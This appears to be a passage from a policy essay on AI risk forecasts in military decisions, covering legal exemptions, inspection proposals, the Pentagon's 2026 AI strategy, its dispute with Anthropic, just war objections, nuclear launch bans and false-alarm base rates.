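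*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance is likely to make this difficult. Other negotiations are unlikely to fill the gap. Talks on autonomous weapons do not cover forecasts, and a review conference in November 2026 did not settle their next mandate, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

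### The military exemptions in binding AI law

Europe has two binding instruments on AI, and both leave out the systems that states use to decide on military force. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires documentation, logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defence. It also lets states leave out activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law.

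If a company sold the same forecasting system to a defence ministry and an aid agency, the system's use would not be exclusively military, and the EU AI Act could apply to it. The Act's strictest duties probably would not apply, because conflict forecasting is not on its list of high-risk uses. An employer in Europe that uses AI to sort job applications may therefore face stricter rules than a ministry that uses it to judge whether a neighbour will invade.

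Governments defend such exemptions by citing secrecy and each state's responsibility for its own defence. These are reasons to use a separate procedure with cleared examiners, but not to leave a model unexamined. In Erskine's report, Sarah Logan of the ANU argues against "wholesale exceptions" in Australia. She wants security agencies to join the government's wider discussions on AI safety, even if the resulting guidelines do not apply to them.

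### Human Rights Watch's case for firmer rules

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the Geneva exchanges, argues that existing law forbids much of what armies are doing. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on an attacker being able to foresee how its methods will perform. That requires testing, and armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Human Rights Watch concludes that an army can't comply with the law if it uses a system it doesn't understand, whether or not civilians die.

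Armies are only required to take feasible precautions, and they can say that little is feasible when decisions must be fast. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chose an AI system for its speed created that time pressure itself and cannot use it as an excuse. The same reasoning could apply to a government whose automated defences left it no time for judgement before a war.

The organisation separately wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. For decision-support systems, it asks for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have ensured meaningful human control, reliable systems and transparency. It also wants red lines, new law where existing rules fall short, and shared good practice on testing, auditing and reviews after an attack. These demands concern targeting, so they might not cover a forecast that led to the war itself.

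Human rights law may apply more broadly. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) told the Geneva meeting that human rights law binds states in peace and war, throughout the life of an AI system. That would include the years when developers train a forecasting model. The UN's Human Rights Committee also considers that a state whose aggression kills people violates the right to life.

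Victims would have difficulty finding a court to hear their case. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case about NATO's 1999 bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because the victims were not within the attacking states' jurisdiction. People killed because of a false warning might likewise have rights that no court could enforce. A treaty could create a court for these cases, but it would bind only the states that joined. The governments most likely to use these systems seem unlikely to join, since they are voting against a three-day meeting.

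### Would any state open its models to others?

The main objection to outside checks is that no state will show a rival how it predicts war. There are good military reasons for this secrecy. If a rival learned that moving field hospitals raised the estimated risk of war, it could leave them behind until the last moment, or move them to provoke a false alarm. The model's inputs might also reveal which of the rival's generals the state was wiretapping. I know of no convincing answer to this objection when it comes to giving adversaries full access, but the better replies propose checks that need much less access.

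Confidence-building measures are the least intrusive option. In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala of Monash University recommends regular dialogue, exchanges of information and voluntary moratoriums on AI in nuclear command. Such measures can make a forecast more accurate without revealing the model. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and North American states and others, a government should announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead. An analyst with such notice would have an innocent explanation for any new field hospitals. But the explanation may be false, as when Russia said troops near Ukraine were on exercise shortly before it invaded in February 2022. Garcia considers these measures underdeveloped for military AI, and argues that secrecy encourages states to assume the worst about one another.

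Shared test standards would let each state test its own model without giving outsiders access to it. States could agree to keep a log of all forecasts, a written definition of "attack" and a count of false alarms for any model that warns of attack. Governments might grade their own models leniently, but common tests would still be better than tests that each government designs for itself. After a disputed war, other states could at least ask for the results that the government had agreed to keep.

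Allies can go further because they already share secrets. Deeks recommends that the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, test how their AI systems interact in cooperative and adversarial settings. Zala adds that risk assessments should cover early-warning intelligence from allies without nuclear weapons. Otherwise, an error in an Australian model could end up in an American nuclear warning without anyone in Washington having examined the model.

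An ally's agreement is stronger evidence when it rests on separate sources. Suppose two allies' models each have a 20% chance of raising a false alarm in a given crisis. If their errors are independent, both will raise one only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both rely on the same intercepted messages, the figure could be close to 20%, and the second alarm would add almost no evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on an informant known as Curveball. German intelligence handled him, American agencies could not question him freely, and later national inquiries found his claims worthless. An allied reviewer should therefore trace each model's sources before comparing their risk estimates.

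Allies do not represent the people who would be bombed, and they also have interests of their own. A country that relies on American protection may hesitate to say that the evidence for an American warning is weak, although France and Germany openly opposed the Iraq war.

An outside body could instead inspect the process rather than the code. *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (Arguello, 2026), a brief based on remarks at the Geneva exchanges, focuses on matters such as checks before purchase, auditability and incident reporting. For the minister's 90%, an inspector could ask who set the threshold, whether anyone challenged the score, and whether the caveats reached the minister, and a rival could not use the answers to work out how to fool the model.

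International bodies already have limited access in other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee aviation safety, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter sensitive sites while the host covers equipment unrelated to the inspection. States accept aviation audits partly because their airlines need to land abroad. A state with a forecasting model has no comparable incentive unless its allies require an inspection before it can use their bases or intelligence.

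Process inspection can also miss a bad model, because a ministry might have complete logs and a diligent challenge team but still use a model that is wrong about a particular neighbour. Still, many of the failures that can lead a state from a doubtful score to war happen outside the code, such as a lost caveat or a threshold that nobody approved.

Some of the need for secrecy fades with time. A government could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's forecast log, a short string of characters computed from the file. The string would not reveal the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different string. Years later, when the model was obsolete, an inquiry could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had rewritten the logs since the war began, but not that the logs were complete to begin with. International investigators, such as the UN fact-finding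 mission on the Minab school strike, usually arrive after the harm and depend on what others have kept.

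## The view that commanders should decide, with few outside checks

Inspections, hearings and tests all take time, and the Pentagon's leaders believe the United States has little to spare. They want commanders to get the newest AI quickly, use it for anything the law allows, and answer for the results. On this view, very few outsiders should be able to delay a system or attach conditions to its use.

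### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In one of them, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the argument more briefly, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

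Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and tells buyers to make this a primary criterion. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, which might include the Pentagon's own testing rules and even parts of Directive 3000.09.

Hegseth also orders the department to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that mentions "test and evaluation and certification". The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts some testing as a blocker, though he could mean obstacles to testing.

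Two of the strategy's seven lead projects could produce or use risk estimates. Agent Network will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo doesn't elaborate, but anyone who pressures a rival and interprets the response would probably want a forecast of it.

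The strategy includes some checking. Each project has one accountable leader who must show progress every month, and developers must gather feedback from operators within days. A defender could argue that this works better than an outside audit, because soldiers who use the software every day will notice faults that a visiting inspector would miss.

That is plausible for targeting, where an analyst can see from the satellite image that the "missile launcher" is a lorry. It is less plausible for the minister's 90% forecast, because nobody learns for up to 30 days whether it was right. If suppliers released a better model every two months and the Pentagon switched each time, each model would have only about a month of completed forecasts before the next one replaced it. The strategy also measures success by speed of deployment, usage and "mission impact". Mission impact might include accuracy,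 but Hegseth does not ask for error rates.

### Commanders already answer for their decisions

The part of the case about commanders' legal responsibility comes from other official statements, because the strategy does not discuss it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. It also quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche, who wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander-in-chief and the department. Trump's June 2026 memorandum also holds commanders accountable for lawful use.

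Commanders answer for the orders they give. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Auditors face nothing similar. Defenders of this view can add that outside approval might weaken a commander's sense of responsibility, since the commander could point to the auditor's certificate after a bad strike.

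The doctrine does not fit software well, because a program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The commander is still responsible for the order itself, but a commander who reasonably believed a wrong target label has usually committed no crime.

Military personnel have often faced only mild consequences for mistaken strikes, even when no AI was involved. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon punished nobody.

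The argument is even weaker for a decision to go to war. The president makes that decision and has no military superior, so it falls to Congress and the voters to hold the president accountable, and they may learn about a faulty estimate only after the war has begun.

### Rivals will not wait

If an enemy's artillery can find and hit a target in three minutes, a force that needs an hour to do the same will lose guns and crews. An army that waited a year for an audit would fight that year with older tools, whether or not the enemy audited its own tools. The danger of delay is a good reason to keep checks short for targeting, and a better one for missile defence, where operators may have only seconds to act.

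This argument does not easily apply to a 30-day warning. The minister has time to ask questions, and a false alarm is no less dangerous because a rival has a faster model. Each side's rush to adopt AI can also give the other a reason to hurry.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

As evidence of efficiency, defenders of this view can most readily cite Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who report that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that took some 2,000 people in 2003.

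This compares an exercise with a real war almost two decades earlier, in 2003, and no second team did the same exercise without Maven. By 2022 the Army also had faster networks, better sensors and shared databases, which save labour without any machine learning. Still, a hundredfold difference is so large that the software very probably saved a good deal of work.

The comparison measured speed and staffing, not accuracy. Suppose a targeting team handles 100 targets a day and mislabels three of them. At ten times the pace, it would make 30 errors a day at the same error rate, and ten if the software cut the rate to 1%. Whether more civilians would die depends partly on whether the force would eventually have struck the extra targets anyway. It also depends on who left the team, because some of them may have been the people who caught mistakes.

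### A duty to use the better tool

Delay can kill civilians as well as soldiers. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes a month and its staff misidentify 5% of the targets, while a new system would misidentify 3%. Each month without the system means 20 more wrong strikes. A six-month audit would therefore lead to 120 more, and no incident report would attribute the casualties to the audit.

The legal rule on precautions gives this argument some support, because a commander who does not use an available tool that would reduce civilian harm seems to have neglected a feasible precaution. In 2018, the United States made a related argument when it told the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons that new weapons technology could reduce civilian casualties.

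The argument also applies to warnings of war. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence considered an Egyptian and Syrian attack unlikely until a few hours before it came. A government that held off using a better warning model while auditors examined it would bear some of the blame for a similar surprise.

Defenders are right that the existing method also kills people, and critics should count those deaths. But the defenders' argument depends on the new system being better. If its true error rate were 7%, skipping the audit would cause 20 more wrong strikes a month instead of preventing 20. The commander can learn whether the system is better only by testing it. The XVIII Airborne Corps figure can't settle this, because it doesn't measure errors.

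The test need not take six months. For one month, the system could label the same 1,000 targets as the existing staff, without affecting decisions, while a separate team established what each target really was. If the staff made about 50 errors and the system made about 30, that would be reasonably good evidence that the system is an improvement. The moral argument therefore supports testing the system quickly, and perhaps continuing to audit it after deployment, rather than using it untested because it might be better.

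### The dispute with Anthropic

A commander's freedom to use a model also depends on the supplier's terms. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, clashed with the Pentagon over such terms in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Hegseth's January strategy then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language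 into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

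The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive one, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that its leaders had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. He later said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for an exception to the company's restrictions.

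Amodei answered that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling.

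| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive, as the majority reads it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
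| Present status | Set aside | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those contractors run for it, but other agencies can use it.

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges disagreed more directly about motive. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, while the appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

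Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

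### Suppliers as a check on the state

Even if Anthropic had kept both restrictions, they would hardly have affected these risk estimates. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and a target list that an analyst approves is not autonomous warfare in the usual sense, so Claude could have produced the minister's 90% estimate without breaching either restriction.

Suppliers also have little power to enforce their terms. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a contractor, a leak or the news. It could then end the contract, but Hegseth had already told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from.

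There are good reasons not to give suppliers more power. Nobody elected them, and a general can't plan an operation around a company that may object halfway through. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this second point about "operational uncertainty" in a response to Lin's ruling (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports an answer from Anthropic's lawyer, who said the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. It seems right for the state to decide what force to use while the company decides what to sell.

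Suppliers can still tell the buyer where a model fails without trying to control military decisions. A company can warn that it never tested its forecasting model on naval blockades, just as an engine maker publishes a maximum safe temperature. "Any lawful use" language need not prevent such warnings. Anthropic based its restriction on autonomous weapons partly on a warning of this kind, whereas its restriction on surveillance owed more to its view of what the law should forbid.

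The appeals court's ruling could make suppliers less forthcoming. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Under the majority's reasoning, a company that accepted the contract term and then reported a flaw would be safer than Anthropic was. But a company with billions of dollars at stake may still hesitate to report problems that an auditor would need to know about.

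### Can the commander examine the recommendation?

The critics' best answer to this view is that command responsibility assumes commanders can examine the basis of a recommendation. When a staff officer identifies a building as a headquarters, the commander can ask how the officer knows, see the intercepted message, and ask how old it is. When a neural network scores the building, the commander can't tell whether the message on the screen produced the score. If commanders can't discover that a recommendation is wrong, punishing them for acting on it amounts to punishing bad luck, but excusing them may leave nobody responsible.

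Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the Defense Department's National Defense University, argue that the department's AI initiative reconfigures decision-making authority. If so, the officer who signs an order may not have made the whole decision.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic strengthens this objection. Michael described Claude as a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If the department can't tell whether a model has a hidden bias, a colonel with two minutes to approve a strike is unlikely to detect one.

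Defenders reply that commanders have always relied on sources they could not examine, such as anonymous informants or radars whose circuits they did not understand. A commander who cannot examine a model can still ask how often it has been right, compare its output with other intelligence, and reject it. Under the law, commanders must act reasonably on the information they have. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet advance that never came, and the tribunal judged his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time.

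Commanders can reasonably trust a radar because someone has tested it and recorded when it fails. They can't run such tests themselves during a war. Defenders of leaving the decision to commanders can accept this and still see no need for outside checks, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. Those tests help the commander only if the results, including the kinds of target on which the model did badly, reach the person approving the strike.

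## The view that some of these estimates should not be used

Some critics object to certain uses of risk estimates even when the model is accurate, its operators are careful and its records are complete. They argue that a programmer can't turn disputed law into code without taking a side, that officials who are given a number may leave moral and political questions out of a decision about war, and that no error rate is low enough for decisions about nuclear weapons. Each argument rules out different uses, but all three would still allow most forecasts of attack.

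### Choosing a number for "imminent"

Governments already use algorithms to allocate welfare benefits and decide who may not fly. Deeks and colleagues note that turning legal rules into code has been difficult even in these areas. They expect more trouble in international law, where the rules are more general and states agree less about what they mean. A programmer would have to reduce necessity and proportionality, which depend heavily on context, to a series of yes-or-no steps.

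Suppose a defence ministry asks a programmer to give its forecasting model a warning light that comes on when an attack is "imminent". Today the model estimates the chance of attack at 2% within two days, 35% within ten days and 90% within 30 days. Intelligence indicates that in ten days the rival will move its missiles into tunnels, where no strike could reach them. The programmer sets the threshold at an 80% chance of attack, and then has to choose a time limit.

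| Reading of the law | What the programmer enters | The light today |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence begins only when an armed attack occurs | No forecast ever counts | Off |
| The *Caroline* formula, with "no moment for deliberation" | Two days | Off, because the chance is 2% |
| The last feasible window for defence | The date when defence stops working | Off, but on in ten days if the forecast holds |
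| Force against a specific and serious threat, even if it is not imminent | 30 days, or no limit | On, because the chance is 90% |

The forecast is the same in every row. States or scholars have defended each of these readings, but the minister sees only whether the light is on. The 80% threshold is just as open to dispute, and if the programmer had chosen 95%, the light would be off in every row.

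An auditor could find both numbers in the code and confirm that the light follows them, but couldn't say whether they are right, because states have not agreed on what they should be. The ministry could end the secrecy by having its legal adviser choose the numbers and publishing the choice, but officials would still see one disputed reading of the law presented as fact. The choice would also go out of date. Deeks and colleagues point out that a state's approach to the law on force varies with context and with changes of government, so the code would need constant debate and rewriting.

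The ministry could leave out the light. If the model gives the chance of an attack by each of several dates, lawyers can use those figures to argue about imminence. The difficulty of encoding law is therefore a good reason to ban outputs that state a legal conclusion, such as "imminent" or "necessary", but a weak reason to ban the forecast.

This problem is harder to avoid in automated defence, because no lawyer reviews the model's output before the system responds. Unless the system is purely protective, its programmers have to encode a disputed rule.

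Human Rights Watch similarly argues that, in targeting, a statistical inference can't replace the qualitative judgement of whether civilian harm would be excessive. The organisation fears that states will start to treat probabilities as legal assessments, gradually weakening protection for civilians. If a screen turned green whenever a strike would probably kill fewer than ten civilians, staff might come to regard nine deaths as lawful regardless of the target's military value.

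Armies used such numbers before machine learning, though not always to settle legal questions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reportedly needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes likely to kill more than about 30 civilians. The military used that threshold to determine who had to make the judgement, which is safer than using one to determine whether a strike is lawful.

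### Renic's argument from just war theory

A government could keep every legal term out of its software and still ask a model whether it would win. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers that question from within the just war tradition, a body of moral thought that permits some wars but sets conditions on them. He tests AI on two of its principles:

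- *Reasonable prospect of success* tells leaders not to wage a war they are unlikely to win, because war ruins innocent lives on a large scale and a hopeless one does so for nothing.
- *Probability of escalation* applies to limited force, such as a single missile strike, a raid or a temporary no-fly zone. It discourages such force when it is likely to grow into open war.

Renic chose these two because they look like the best case for AI. Both depend on estimating chances, which human leaders have done badly. Leaders have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration, and have regularly overestimated how easily they would win. Experts have also underestimated a defender's chances. In February 2022 many in Russia and the West expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Anger does not affect a model, and a model can process far more data than a cabinet can.

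His first doubt is about the answers a model would give. It may learn from biased data or invent things, and its errors may be harder to find than a general's. "Success" also has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model might put these at, say, 10%, 25% and 80%, and a minister who heard only one figure would learn very little. Since success means something different in almost every war, past wars may not be comparable enough to learn from. A model can count tanks and money much more easily than morale, will or luck, so it will tend to leave out some of what decides wars.

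Renic worries more that leaders will stop asking the right questions. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead, and gave too little attention to Vietnamese history and to what the Vietnamese wanted. He thinks a good enough model would have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya in 2011. The country then collapsed politically, and slave markets appeared there. For Renic, a prospect of success matters morally only if success includes a just peace, and what that peace should look like and what losses would be acceptable to achieve it are not technical questions.

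Limited force adds another danger, because people tend to prefer doing something to doing nothing, even when doing nothing is wiser. Renic gives the example of a goalkeeper who dives for a penalty when standing still might be better. He expects systems that constantly present possible actions to strengthen this tendency. As evidence, he cites an account of Israeli personnel who spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system had marked. He admits the parallel is imperfect, since the personnel were choosing targets in a war that had already begun.

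### Is a guess better without a number?

The best reply to this view is that leaders can't avoid estimating their chances. A president who orders a raid has assumed that it will probably work, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. If Deeks and colleagues are right to doubt that leaders weigh such risks the way health officials do, many of these assumptions go unexamined.

An estimate given in words can also hide poor odds. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. If the memo had said 25%, somebody might have asked why the government was going ahead. An explicit number also lets officials compare the forecast with what happened and ask what "success" meant.

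The Vietnam War shows the limits of this reply. Its body counts were explicit and sceptics challenged them, but the counts still shaped the war because the government measured progress by them. Being able to challenge a number helps little if the people who doubt it lack time or influence.

Still, Renic's examples are an argument against relying on a single headline figure more than against using estimates at all. Before the Libyan intervention, officials could have asked for a second estimate, of how likely Libya was to have a working government five years later. That estimate might have been poor, but asking for it would have drawn attention to the peace that Renic accuses them of neglecting. Leaders could also write down the peace they want before they see any estimates, and require every list of options to include doing nothing.

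Renic doesn't ask for a ban. He expects governments to adopt these systems anyway, because of arms races, the pursuit of profit and optimism about technology. He wants them to leave time in the process for leaders to deliberate, and to look for the points at which people can no longer reason morally or overrule the system. A government that found such a point and couldn't remove it would have a good reason to stop using the system there.

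### Nuclear launch

Critics have a simpler argument against using these estimates for nuclear weapons, because nobody could correct a mistaken launch afterwards. Suppose an automatic launch system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake in any year. That error rate would be excellent for a system that labels buildings, but over 50 years the chance of a mistaken launch would be almost 5%. An auditor couldn't confirm even that rate from experience, because being 95% confident of it would require about 3,000 years of operation without an accident. Simulations would take less time, but they might leave out the event that would cause a real failure.

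Several governments have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under a 2022 Pentagon rule, quoted by the website techyes, the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, which a later government could drop.

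American legislators have tried to set a legal limit since at least 2023, when members of both parties sought to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's 2026 draft defence bill would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association calls this prohibition categorical, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says only that the measure "essentially bans" AI launches, and quotes an exception for systems that include "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg's summary leaves it unclear whether that exception covers nuclear weapons, which would make the ban much weaker than it sounds, or only other lethal force.

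Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), goes further and would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select nuclear targets as well as to carry out a launch. The committee did not adopt the ban on targeting. There is a good case for that ban, because a president with minutes to decide will probably choose from existing attack plans, and whoever wrote those plans has made much of the decision. But the bill does not define "selection". If software finds a mobile missile launcher in a satellite image and an officer adds it to a nuclear plan, the Pentagon could say that the officer selected the target.

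The bill also contradicts itself on nuclear weapons. One section lists nuclear target selection and launch among the "high-consequence" uses of AI that a senior official may approve after testing, but a later section bans both outright. The ban presumably takes precedence, but Congress should settle this itself rather than leave it to the Pentagon's lawyers.

According to Responsible Statecraft, Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her bill as an amendment to the annual defence act. The sources cited here do not show whether the compromise text from the Senate Armed Services Committee includes either nuclear ban.

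The main military objection to a launch ban is that an enemy might kill the leadership before it can order a launch. Deeks and colleagues mention such an attack as a case where a state might need to let an algorithm decide. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it had the same fear, but even that system reportedly left the final step to a small crew in a bunker. A government can also delegate authority to surviving officers, so it can prepare for such an attack without a machine that launches on its own.

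### A human decision based on an automated warning

None of these bans would stop a state from using a model to warn its president that missiles are on their way. The US defence act for 2025 expressly allows AI in early warning while keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode is an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision.

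A ban on automated launch would still matter. If a warning system produced one convincing false alarm every 20 years and could launch by itself, it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 20 years. If a president had to approve each launch and rejected 95% of false alarms, a mistaken war would start about once every 400 years, but if the president trusted the system and rejected only half of them, it would be once every 40. These figures are invented, but they show that the ban's value depends on whether the president has any independent reason to doubt the warning.

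In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. If a model had combined the satellite and radar data into a single risk score of 90%, he might not have known that they conflicted.

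Banning AI from warning systems altogether would be harder to defend. American computers produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980 without any machine learning, and a good model might recognise such faults sooner. Renic also cites work by Holmes and Wheeler, who think that AI insights combined with human empathy could reduce the risk of escalation in a nuclear crisis. A better rule would let AI analyse the data but require that people see the satellite and radar evidence separately. A president could then check the model's estimate against that evidence, if there was time.

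Gillibrand's bill contains part of such a rule. For high-consequence uses, the people responsible must have the information they need to understand important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Neural networks are hard to interpret, so this exception could greatly weaken the requirement for them. The bill also omits nuclear warning from the list of uses that the defense secretary must treat as high-consequence, although its definition of high-consequence uses mentions nuclear command and control.

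### Where the line could be drawn

The American proposals differ slightly but importantly in what they would prohibit. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, summarised in CongressDocket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would stop AI from carrying out a launch. The HALO Act, according to MeriTalk, would forbid the Pentagon from removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

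| What the rule forbids or requires | Who proposes it | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not carry out a nuclear launch | Slotkin | AI in nuclear targeting and warning |
| AI may not make the decision to launch | The Senate committee | AI in nuclear targeting and warning |
| AI may not select nuclear targets or carry out a launch | Gillibrand | AI in nuclear warning |
| People must take part in informing and executing the president's decision | The Pentagon, in 2022 | AI warnings that a person reviews |
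| AI may not be the basis for any targeting decision until safeguards exist | Human Rights Watch | Forecasts of attack, since these select no target |

All of these rules would allow the minister's 90% estimate. A critic told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That criticism is fair for forecasts of war. The case for banning these forecasts would have to rest on whether anyone can show that they are accurate, which is a statistical question.

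Even a clear ban would need someone to enforce it. An outside observer can't tell a president who weighs a warning from one who approves whatever the system recommends, so an inspector would have to watch launch exercises that included false alarms and count how often the person in charge rejected those alarms.

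## Can anyone verify an estimate of the risk of war?

Whether states should use forecasts of attack depends partly on whether anyone can show that the forecasts are accurate. Deeks and colleagues want officials to know a model's error rates before they rely on it, while the Pentagon's 2026 strategy relies more on users to find faults once a model is in use. An auditor can check a sample of target labels and count the errors, but attacks between states are too rare to check forecasts of them this way.

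### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one month in 1,000 precedes an attack, and that a warning system flags 95% of those months and 2% of quiet months. In 100,000 months, 100 would precede an attack, and the system would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 quiet months. Of its 2,093 alarms, 95 would be right, or about 4.5%.

Such an alarm would still be useful. The chance of attack is 4.5% when the alarm sounds, compared with 0.1% otherwise expected, which is a good reason for an analyst to look harder. But a government that struck first after every alarm would be wrong about 21 times in 22. If it watched 20 rivals, it would get about five false alarms a year.

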